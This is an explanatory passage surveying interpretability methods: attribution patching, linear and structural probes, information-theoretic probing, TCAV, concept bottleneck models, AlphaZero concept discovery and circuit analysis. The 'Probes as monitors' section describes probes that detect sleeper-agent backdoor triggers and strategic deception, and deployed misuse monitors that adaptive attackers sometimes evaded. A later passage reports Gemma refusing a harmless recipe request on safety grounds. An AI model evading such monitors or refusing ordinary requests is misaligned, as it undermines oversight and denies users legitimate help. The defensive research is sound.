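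The mathematics has meanwhile found a second use in circuit research, because nothing in the gradient formula requires x to be an input. It can equally be an activation. To find out which of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads matter for the Mary sentence, a researcher could use activation patching with a second prompt, at the cost of one run per head. Attribution patching estimates all 144 effects together, from one run on each prompt and one backward pass:

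$$\Delta S \approx (a_{\text{other}}-a)\cdot\frac{\partial S}{\partial a}$$

This method applies the linear approximation of Simonyan and colleagues to activations. It has the same weakness where the function is flat, so some circuit researchers have switched to integrated gradients. It also depends on a baseline, which here is the second prompt. If that prompt is the same sentence with Mary as the repeated name, the scores concern the choice between Mary and John, and a different second prompt might pick out different heads.

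Attribution is now common in mechanistic interpretability, and the 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* describes it as a foundational building block of the field. Circuit papers also still present attention patterns as saliency maps over the input, though Saphra and Wiegreffe note that these papers more often support the maps with interventions. A circuit researcher can check attribution scores in the same way, by patching the highest-scoring heads and comparing the change in output with the estimate.

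## Information decoded from internal activity

Patching an attention head shows how much it matters for the choice of "Mary", but not what its activations represent. The circuit account rests on the assumption that they carry the repeated name in a form later heads can use. Probing researchers think people should test that assumption first, to establish whether the model represents a piece of information before asking how it uses it.

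Much of the case for this order is about measurement. When two attribution methods give different explanations of a prediction, there is usually no correct answer to compare them with. A probe is tested on whether it predicts labels that people fixed in advance, on examples it wasn't trained on, so it is clear when it fails. Another laboratory with the same model and labels can repeat the measurement. Probes can also detect things that a model's output doesn't reveal, such as whether an answer is honest, which has made them attractive to companies that need to monitor their models.

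### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether some layer of a language model represents parts of speech. They run the model on thousands of sentences in which linguists have tagged every word, and save the layer's activations for each word as a list of numbers h. The model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then trains a small classifier, most simply

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

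where W and b are the probe's only adjustable numbers and softmax turns its scores into probabilities for the possible tags. Finally they measure its accuracy on sentences they had set aside, and do the same for every other layer.

The linear version comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Alain and Bengio used probes to predict an image's category from each layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier. The probe's error was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, and it fell at almost every step between. This regularity surprised them because training rewards only the final output. They also probed a small, untrained network for handwritten digits. Its random layers alone cut the error from 8% to 2%, so a good score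 doesn't by itself show that a network has learned anything.

Language researchers moved on from single words to the relations between them. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) probed four models for a range of syntactic and semantic relations. For the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", a probe of their kind receives only the activations for "chef" and "was" and must identify one as the subject of the other. Any information it uses about the remaining words must therefore come from those activations.

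### Syntax as distance

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested a much more specific idea, that a model's activations contain the entire parse tree of a sentence as a pattern of distances. A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on. The chef sentence contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who has no food, and the tree reflects this. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the work, points out that "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away (through "to", "ran" and "chef").

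The hypothesis is that a single matrix B exists, the same for all sentences, such that for any two words i and j

$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2 \approx d_T(i,j)$$

where d_T is the number of links between them. Hewitt and Manning found B by minimising the average error over all pairs of words in a collection of parsed newspaper sentences:

$$\min_B \sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_T(i,j)-\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\Big|$$

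Here ℓ indexes the sentences and |s_ℓ| is the length of sentence ℓ. They squared the distance because it worked better, but there is also a geometrical reason. If each link of the tree is a step of length one at right angles to all the other steps, then by Pythagoras the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. Any tree therefore fits perfectly in a space with enough dimensions. A companion probe uses ‖Bh‖² to predict a word's depth, which is the number of links between it and the top of the tree.

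To score the probe, they linked the words of each test sentence by the shortest predicted distances and counted how many links matched the human parse. The probe got 82.5% of the links right with activations from BERT-large, a transformer Google released in 2018, and 77.0% with activations from ELMo, an older recurrent model. For comparison, linking each word to the next one gave 48.9%, and probing ELMo's word vectors after passing them through an untrained network gave 59.8%. The models have 1,024 activations per word at these layers, but letting B keep more than 64 or 128 dimensions didn't improve the results further, so syntax seems to take up a fairly small part of the space.

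Hewitt and Manning expected that almost any deep network trained on the same activations would parse better than their structural probe. They used the probe to test a claim about the activations' geometry that could easily have been false, not to build a good parser. A deep network's success would show only that the tree can somehow be worked out from the activations.

### The information was already in the text

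Many researchers preferred simple probes because a large probe might succeed by learning grammar from the labelled examples, regardless of what the model represented. Some therefore limited the probe's size or used control tasks, which check whether the same probe can learn random labels.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that this preference was backwards. If probing is meant to measure how much information activations R contain about a property T, the natural quantity is their mutual information,

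$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty left once R is known. Nobody can compute H(T|R) exactly. A probe q gives an estimate H_q(T|R), the average number of bits by which its predictions fall short of certainty, and this can never be lower than the true value. So

$$I(T;R)\ge H(T)-H_q(T\mid R)$$

and the better the probe predicts, the closer the estimate comes to the truth. On this view, a researcher who deliberately uses a weak probe just gets a worse estimate.

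They then showed that the true value isn't worth estimating. A theorem called the data processing inequality says that a calculation on some data can lose information about a property but can't add any. BERT's activations are the result of a calculation on the sentence S. If no two sentences produce identical activations, which is a safe assumption with so many real numbers, the calculation can also run backwards, and

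$$I(T;S)\ \ge\ I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S))\ \ge\ I\big(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big)=I(T;S)$$

The two ends are equal, so the activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. The Mary sentence contains the identity of the repeated name, so any layer from which the whole prompt can be recovered must contain it too. The proof doesn't depend on training, so it would also hold for a network with random weights, and we would learn about English but nothing about BERT from a perfect probe.

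Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.23 bits with BERT's activations and 0.39 bits with fastText, so context removed a further 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. But in six of the eleven languages they tested, BERT did slightly worse than fastText. BERT's activations also identify the word, so in theory they contain all the information in fastText's list. The probes, which were deep networks, had therefore failed to extract information that was certainly there. Pimentel and colleagues sensibly concluded that researchers should concentrate on how easy information is to extract, and that this needed a proper definition.

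### Measuring how hard it is to extract

Alain and Bengio argued in 2016 that a network's contribution is to put information into a useful form. To illustrate this, they printed a photograph of a lion beside the raw contents of an image file and remarked that a human brain could process only the photograph in time to save a life.

Two ways of making this precise appeared within a few weeks of Pimentel and colleagues' paper. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, counted the bits needed to send the labels to someone who has only the activations. Alice knows the activations and the labels, and Bob knows the activations. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next portion, after which they retrain on everything sent so far.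 With K possible labels and portions that end at examples t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S, the total cost is

$$L_{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2 K+\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2\frac{1}{q_i(y_j\mid x_j)}$$

where x_j stands for the activations of example j, y_j for its label and q_i for the probe trained on the first t_i examples. If the pattern is easy to learn, the probe is good after a few examples and the rest of the labels are cheap to send. Another version charges for the probe itself, whose weights are θ:

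$$L_{\text{var}}=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_i\log_2 p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

The KL term is the description length of the probe's weights. It grows as the weights' distribution after training, β, moves away from α, a distribution that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand.

The two versions gave similar results, and both distinguished cases that accuracy did not. The table compares the first layer above the word vectors in ELMo with the same layer with random weights.

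| Property | Accuracy, trained and random | Online code in kilobits, trained and random |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8% and 95.7% | 192 and 294 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4% and 77.6% | 570 and 1,081 |
| Grammatical relation | 94.0% and 90.3% | 74 and 106 |
| Named entities | 95.0% and 93.5% | 27 and 35 |

For parts of speech, the random network's accuracy is only two points lower, but its code is 50% longer. Voita and Titov also varied the probe's size. On ELMo's word vectors, accuracy was higher for random tags than for real ones in eight out of ten settings, but the real tags always had the shorter code.

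Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition of information. They fix a family V of allowed predictors, for example all linear classifiers, and define

$$H_V(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big],\qquad I_V(X\to Y)=H_V(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_V(Y\mid X)$$

The first expression is the uncertainty that remains with the best predictor in the family, and ∅ means that the predictor sees nothing. If V contains every possible function, I_V is ordinary mutual information. If V is more limited, a calculation can create usable information. For example, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the decrypted text, but the decrypted text is more useful to anyone without the key.

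A layer can increase usable information without increasing mutual information. Suppose two activations are each 0 or 1 at random, and a sentence has some property when exactly one of them is 1. Together they determine the property, so their mutual information with it is one bit. Measured by log loss, no linear classifier can do better than guessing, so the usable information for linear classifiers is zero. If the next layer computes the answer and stores it as a single activation, usable information rises to one bit while mutual information stays the same. The 2026 paper *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* relies on the same distinction between usable and mutual information.

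Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used this theory to answer Pimentel and colleagues directly. They accepted the proof but concluded that estimating mutual information had never been the goal of probing. They also wanted to measure what activations φ add to a simpler baseline B, such as the word alone. Their method trains one probe on both and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activations, and subtracts:

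$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\varphi])-\mathrm{Perf}([B;0])$$

Earlier studies had decoded less information about parts of speech from ELMo's upper layer than from the layer below it. When Hewitt and colleagues compared each layer with the word vectors in the usual way, they got 0.20 bits for the lower layer and 0.16 for the upper one. Their new method gave 0.22 and 0.20. Most of the information the upper layer had lost was also available from the word itself.

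These replies show that probing isn't trivial, but they also make a statement like "BERT represents syntax" incomplete, because its truth depends on the family of probes, and researchers still disagree about which family to use. Linear probes are a reasonable choice, since a transformer's own components begin by applying linear maps to the activations. Hewitt and colleagues prefer to treat the family as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property, a description that fits the structural probe well.

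### Probes as monitors

In 2025 and 2026, people began using probes to detect harmful requests, a task for which this dispute hardly matters. They need the most accurate detector they can run, whatever form the information takes, so Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the best available probe is right for this task.

Some safety probes are still very simple. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 test on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe was the difference between average activations on pairs of prompts, such as a pair in which the model answers "yes" and then "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. It had an AUROC above 99%, meaning it gave a triggered prompt a higher score than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Triggered and ordinary prompts may have been unusually easy to tell apart, because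 their activations differed so much that many other directions would have worked. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues looked for less artificial deception in a Llama model. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, their probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses. They still considered this too weak to be a robust defence.

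Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that the best probes were about as accurate as using Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low, and Flash's otherwise. It used Flash on 8% of prompts and had a lower error rate than either alone, although the error bars were wide.

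Long prompts caused trouble. A basic linear probe averages its score over all n tokens, so twenty harmful tokens in a document of 20,000 make up a thousandth of the result. Kramár and colleagues replaced the average with a maximum:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_j\,(v_h\cdot y_j)$$

Here x_j is the list of activations for token j, and y_j is that list after a small neural network has transformed it. Each of the H learned directions v_h picks out its highest-scoring token. This worked better on long prompts, but none of the techniques did much to stop attackers who kept adapting their prompts to get past the monitor.

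*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) has the largest reported advantage. Its probe for Reflection AI's model Beam has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the conversation. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to check the text. Running the probe on an extra processor slowed the server's output by 0.6%. When the researchers replayed earlier attacks on Beam, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, though the attackers had not been trying to evade this probe.

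The data processing inequality applies here too. Beam's activations contain no information about the conversation that isn't in its text, so the probe's advantage must come from something else. Beam has already done much of the interpretation. The probe was also trained on over a million passages that a language model had labelled under the company's policy. The test set was labelled in a similar way, which may have favoured the probe over Kimi K3.

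Sparse autoencoders can also be used to build these detectors. They learn many internal features without labels, and a classifier can then use a few of those features instead of raw activations. Saphra and Wiegreffe regard them as unsupervised probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared autoencoder-based classifiers with standard ones on 113 datasets, including cases with little data or noisy labels. The autoencoder-based classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. Someone who already has labels therefore has little reason to use an autoencoder for detection. Unlike a supervised probe, though, an autoencoder can find a feature that nobody had thought to label.

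Software for running probes on live models has also improved. Commercial servers process pieces of many users' requests together, so a monitor has to track which request each activation comes from. *Undercurrent* (2026) is a tool that does this, and it lets a probe either stop an answer midway or monitor it without delaying it. The tool does not include trained probes.

### What probing researchers claim

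A careful probing researcher claims that a particular kind of classifier, called a probe, can recover a property from a given layer better than from a suitable baseline. That is enough to compare layers, check whether a model encodes sensitive information such as a user's ethnicity, or choose what to investigate next. A low score doesn't prove that the property is absent, because the probe may be too simple or the examples too few.

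A high score also doesn't establish that the model uses the property. The information may be left over from an earlier step, or the probe may rely on something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. For this reason, Barez and colleagues, who cover probes at length in their survey, don't count probing on its own as mechanistic interpretability. They do accept it for detection, because a probe can be useful even if nobody knows what it responds to. To test whether the model uses what a probe finds, researchers can intervene on the activations. Amnesic probing erases the property from them, and in a small model trained on the board game Othello, researchers edited the board position that a probe had decoded.

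## Concepts that people already use

Probing researchers mostly take their labels from linguistics or from a company's misuse policy. In concept-based work, the person who needs the explanation supplies the labels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates why with a classifier that recognises doctors in photographs. A saliency map might highlight a face, but someone checking the classifier for bias wants to know whether the person's gender affected the result, and gender isn't a property of any single pixel.

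Pixels and neurons are the wrong units for many professionals too. A radiologist who grades arthritis looks for bone spurs and narrowed joints, so she can check a statement about bone spurs against the x-ray, but not a statement about neuron 212. A judge deciding whether a refusal was lawful may need to know whether it depended on ethnicity, because the law uses that term. If an explanation is supposed to let people check, dispute or correct a decision, it has to use concepts they have. An account in other units, even an accurate one, would first have to be translated into those concepts.

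### A dictionary for neurons

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether single neurons in image networks match concepts that people already use, even though nobody had trained them to. They first built a dataset, Broden, from image collections in which people had labelled regions, mostly down to the pixel. It covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, and one pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

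They then ran every image through a network. Each neuron in these networks produces a map, with one activation for each position in the image. For neuron k, they found the level that its activations exceed only 0.5% of the time and marked the region M where they did. If L is the region that people had labelled with concept c, the match between the two is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

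or the area the regions share, divided by the area that either of them covers. A neuron counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the result is above 0.04. This sounds lax, but the neuron marks very little of each image. If cats took up 5% of the total area, a neuron that was highly active only on cats would still score no more than about 0.1.

People looked at the image regions that most activated each neuron in AlexNet, an early image network, and judged whether labels fit. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the labels from Network Dissection and 91% of the labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, partly because Broden, the labeled image dataset that Network Dissection uses, has few words for simple patterns.

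Bau and colleagues also asked whether single neurons are special, or whether any direction in activation space would match a concept equally well. They applied a random rotation Q to the layer's 256 activations. A network can undo this in its next step, since

$$g(f(x)) = g\big(Q^{\top}Q f(x)\big)$$

so its outputs stay exactly the same. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Two networks can therefore behave identically while only one of them has neurons that people can name. The attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance would give both the same scores. DARPA's Explainable AI programme helped to fund a longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), which again found neurons more interpretable than one would expect of an arbitrary set of axes.

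The method can only find concepts that are in its dictionary. It labelled one neuron "chequered", while human annotators had labelled it "windows". It also misses concepts that are spread over several neurons, and a match between a neuron and a concept doesn't show that the network's prediction depends on that neuron.

### Concepts from a few photographs

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) replaces the dictionary with concepts that users define by collecting examples. The method is called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). Someone who wants to know whether a network relies on stripes to recognise zebras collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. They run both sets through the network, save the activations at one layer, and train a linear classifier, or linear probe, to separate the sets. The concept direction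 v is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

The next step measures how the zebra score h would change if the activations a = f(x) for a zebra photograph moved slightly in that direction:

$$S(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h(a+\epsilon v)-h(a)}{\epsilon}=\nabla h(a)\cdot v$$

This works like gradient saliency, but it measures sensitivity to a concept instead of a pixel. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

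As an example, take a layer with just two activations, and suppose that the boundary between striped and random pictures is the line 3a₁ + 4a₂ = 10. Then v = (0.6, 0.8). If the zebra score is h = 3a₁ − a₂², its gradient is (3, −2a₂), and S = 1.8 − 1.6a₂. Four zebra photographs might give these values:

| Photograph | a₂ | S |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0.2 |
| D | 3 | −3.0 |

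Three of the four values of S are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score uses only the sign of S, so it doesn't reflect how negative photograph D's value is, though that value brings the average down to −0.3. Kim and colleagues mention that one could also use the size.

A set of pictures with nothing in common would also produce a direction and a score. To guard against this, researchers train the classifier many times, typically 500, each time against different random pictures. They use a t-test to check whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5, and discard the concept if not. At one layer this removed "dotted", which had seemed important for zebras. With 500 runs even a small difference from 0.5 can pass, so the test is better evidence that an effect is consistent than that it is large.

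In two widely used image classifiers, TCAV confirmed that red matters for fire engines and stripes for zebras. It also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to aprons, though nobody had trained the networks on gender labels. Thirty pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that arms mattered more for dumbbells than the other concepts tested did.

To test TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues wrote captions on photographs of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, and trained four networks on versions with different shares of wrong captions. They then removed the captions and measured each network's accuracy to find out what it relied on. The TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" followed the results closely. When 50 people looked at saliency maps for two of these networks, they correctly identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, and they were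 about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The comparison isn't quite even, since nobody gave these people TCAV scores to interpret.

A concept direction captures whatever distinguishes the two sets of pictures, which may not be what the user had in mind. When Kim and colleagues made a direction for "CEO" and sorted pictures of stripes by it, pinstripes came first. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Position* that nobody can separate two properties using examples in which they always change together. If a TCAV user's striped pictures all show clothes, the user is also testing for clothes.

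Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, mild disease, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2, which was consistent with the model's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight at grade 1, but TCAV provides no way to do that.

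### Predictions that go through the concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built models that first predict a list of named concepts from an image, ĉ = g(x), and then predict the answer from those concepts alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). A doctor who disagrees with a predicted concept can correct its value and see the new answer.

They trained such models in three ways. Independent training fits f to the true concept labels, sequential training fits it to g's predictions, and joint training fits both parts together by minimising

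$$\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),c_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

where the first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises wrong concepts, and λ sets the balance. One task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 on 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten clinical concepts. The other was to identify 200 species of bird in 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

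| Model | Typical error in arthritis grade (RMSE) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On x-rays, the bottleneck models did as well as the standard model and needed only a quarter of the training data to match it, but they were somewhat less accurate on birds. When the researchers gave each bird species a new type of background after training, the standard model got 62.7% of birds wrong, while the independent and joint bottleneck models each got 48.2% wrong.

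Koh and colleagues also trained linear probes on the standard bird model, which is how a TCAV user would look for concepts. The probes got 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. So concepts that matter to a user may be hard to find in a network that was not trained to represent them.

Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as experts editing the model's predictions, but the researchers simulated the edits by replacing predicted values with labels from the dataset, most of which came from a single radiologist. The bird model needed corrections to several groups of attributes before it improved much, and that simulation assumed an expert who never makes mistakes.

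A correction also doesn't show what causes the patient's condition. If swelling often accompanies arthritis, entering the right value for swelling can make the predicted grade more accurate even if reducing the swelling would not help the joint.

### Scores that contain more than the concept

The main objection to bottleneck models is that a concept score can carry other information, a problem known as leakage. Suppose low bone density also predicts severe arthritis but isn't on the list of concepts. The network could give "bone spur" a score of 0.97 when a patient has both a spur and low density, and 0.91 when the patient has only a spur. Both scores count as "yes", so the concept predictions look perfectly accurate, but f can use the difference. The explanation that the grade is high because of a bone spur would then be partly false. A doctor who confirmed the spur by entering 1 would also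 unknowingly overwrite the information about bone density.

Some of Koh and colleagues' own results look like leakage, in which concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. With λ at 0.01, a joint x-ray model did slightly worse after they replaced its concept scores with the true values, which should have helped if the scores had represented only the named concepts. On birds, joint training was four percentage points more accurate than independent training. Koh and colleagues attribute such gains to joint training's freedom to modify the concepts, which also makes leakage possible. The bird models used raw scores of any size. When the researchers had a joint model pass on probabilities between 0 and 1 instead, its error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, but corrections worked better. They suspected that probabilities made training harder, though the loss of leaked information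 could also explain the result.

Another weakness of the bird labels is that Koh and colleagues assigned them by species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings. A network could therefore recognise a crow by its beak and report the right wing colour without using the wing. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), a critique that uses the same two datasets, distinguishes these species-wide labels from the x-ray labels, which differ between patients with the same grade. It also notes that results depend heavily on λ.

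Independent training is the simplest remedy. Because f learns from true yes-or-no labels, it never learns to use the difference between 0.91 and 0.97. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, models trained this way also improved most when they corrected all the concepts, though they were less accurate without corrections. Rounding the scores would also remove small differences, but it would discard real uncertainty about whether there is a spur. Under joint training, even 112 rounded yes-or-no answers could encode extra information if a few of them can be wrong.

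Leakage helps a model most when the list of concepts is incomplete, because the missing information would improve the answer. Koh and colleagues suggest adding a separate path from the image to the answer for whatever the list leaves out. But this path might also detect bone spurs, in which case a doctor's correction would only partly take effect. They propose restricting what the path can learn, but did not test this.

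### Whose concepts count

Someone has to choose the concepts. Radiologists have already done this for arthritis, where bone spurs and joint narrowing define the grade. Few tasks have such established concepts, and Lee and colleagues point out that lists written by experts do not transfer easily to other tasks, or sometimes even to other datasets. TCAV lets each user choose, which suits a judge and a doctor with different questions. But a concept that suits its user can still be a poor description of what the network does.

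Chess is a good place to study the mismatch because people have spent centuries naming its ideas, and programs now play far better than people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could recover many human concepts from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to 50–65%. They interpret the fall as a drift towards alien representations. It could also mean that the later layers keep mainly the information needed to choose a move.

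Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. AlphaZero examines many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers took the activations z⁺ along the continuation it preferred and z⁻ along an inferior one, and searched for a direction v with as few non-zero entries as possible such that

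$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\qquad\text{at every step } t$$

This method produced many unnamed candidate concepts. The researchers kept a concept only if it was teachable, meaning that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and apply it to new ones. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because directions typical of human games could describe those concepts about as well as directions typical of AlphaZero's games.

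Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each one attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same three or four concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. All four improved. One went from none out of 12 to five, while the one with the best initial score went from six out of 16 to seven out of 15. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

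In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. A few moves later it gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which would have left White losing if the black king had not been weakened.

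The study is small and has no human control group. The researchers also trained the weaker AlphaZero on random positions for comparison, but no grandmaster studied random positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing any of AlphaZero's games might have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to that effect. It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned, because the researchers could describe the concepts only loosely and admit that it isn't obvious what the example positions have in common. Still, the result weakens the assumption that an explanation must use concepts its user already has, at least for expert users with time to study.

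### New words

Been Kim, who co-wrote the TCAV, bottleneck and chess papers, also co-wrote *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), which argues that human words will always fit models badly. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new word, to remind people that the model's concept probably differs from theirs in ways nobody has yet worked out. The same caution applies to the names people give to the features sparse autoencoders find without labels.

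They argue that a long description in ordinary English does not fully replace a word. People could manage without the word "house", but they would have to describe one every time and could not form "houseboat". A useful word is also general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative, and they want explanations to have the same level of detail.

Their method adds a new word w to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it, E_w:

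$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x,y_c,y_r)\big]$$

Here x is a prompt containing the word, and the loss falls as the model comes to prefer the response y_c over y_r. The rest of the model stays the same, so nothing changes for users who don't use the word. One new word made Google's Gemma model much better at keeping to a requested length. Another made its answers more varied. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, and 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number, compared with 69% for ten random guesses. The new word greatly improved Gemma's chances.

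Those two words teach human concepts to a model. A third was meant to work in the other direction, by capturing which responses Gemma itself rates as good. Gemma wrote an effusive recipe when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, and refused on safety grounds when asked for one that was extremely not good. On average, it rated its responses to the first kind of request 3.8 out of 5 and its responses to the second kind 3.2. But the researchers could already see from Gemma's ratings that it often scored refusals lowest, and they could describe this in ordinary English. The experiments are therefore better evidence that new words can control a model than that they help anyone understand it.

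By 2026 the idea had spread to researchers who work on causal claims about models. Joshi and colleagues accept that new words may be necessary, and warn against projecting human concepts onto alien structure. They argue that what people can discover depends on how they can interact with a model, just as nobody can tell a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one by looking at it or weighing it. Circuit researchers would answer that they can inspect and change every part of the network, so they don't need to start from anyone's concepts. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that a complete map of the parts would be enough to understand a model, because biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still do not understand how it works.

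## An algorithm traced through the network

Anyone who has a network's weights can rerun the same computation with one neuron changed, as often as they like, which nobody can do with a living worm. Circuit researchers base their standard of explanation on this. They consider a behaviour explained when someone can restate the computation as steps that others can follow, and when changing a step inside the network has the effect that the account predicts.

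An account of this kind also lets researchers predict how the model will behave on inputs nobody has tried. If GPT-2 small completes the Mary sentence by discarding whichever name occurs twice, it should have trouble choosing between the names when a prompt repeats both. The ordinary human explanation, that John wouldn't give a drink to himself, predicts no such trouble, because mentioning Mary again doesn't change who is giving the drink.

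### Algorithms in the weights

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) started from three claims: features are the basic units of a network, weights connect features into circuits that people can understand, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They identified features with directions in activation space, and often with single neurons. They modelled the list on three claims the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. They called their own claims speculative and had only anecdotal evidence for their third.

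Their best evidence concerned neurons in the image network InceptionV1 that respond to curves. The images they generated to activate such a neuron as strongly as possible contained curves, and so did the photographs that activated it most. When they rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped responding and a neuron for the next orientation started. The weights were also consistent with curve detection. At each point along the curve, they were positive for earlier neurons that detect a small curve at a similar angle and negative for those that detect the opposite curve. Finally, the researchers used their account to set a curve detector's weights by hand, and it behaved much like the original, whereas a saliency map doesn't give enough information to rebuild part of a network.

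Olah and colleagues wanted interpretability to work like a natural science, with claims that an experiment could refute. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing a weight will do. They accepted that such claims would cover far less than claims about a whole model's behaviour.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) applied the programme to language models and compared studying a network's weights to reverse engineering a compiled program. The analogy is a little optimistic, because a compiled program began as code that a person wrote, while a trained network may have no readable version.

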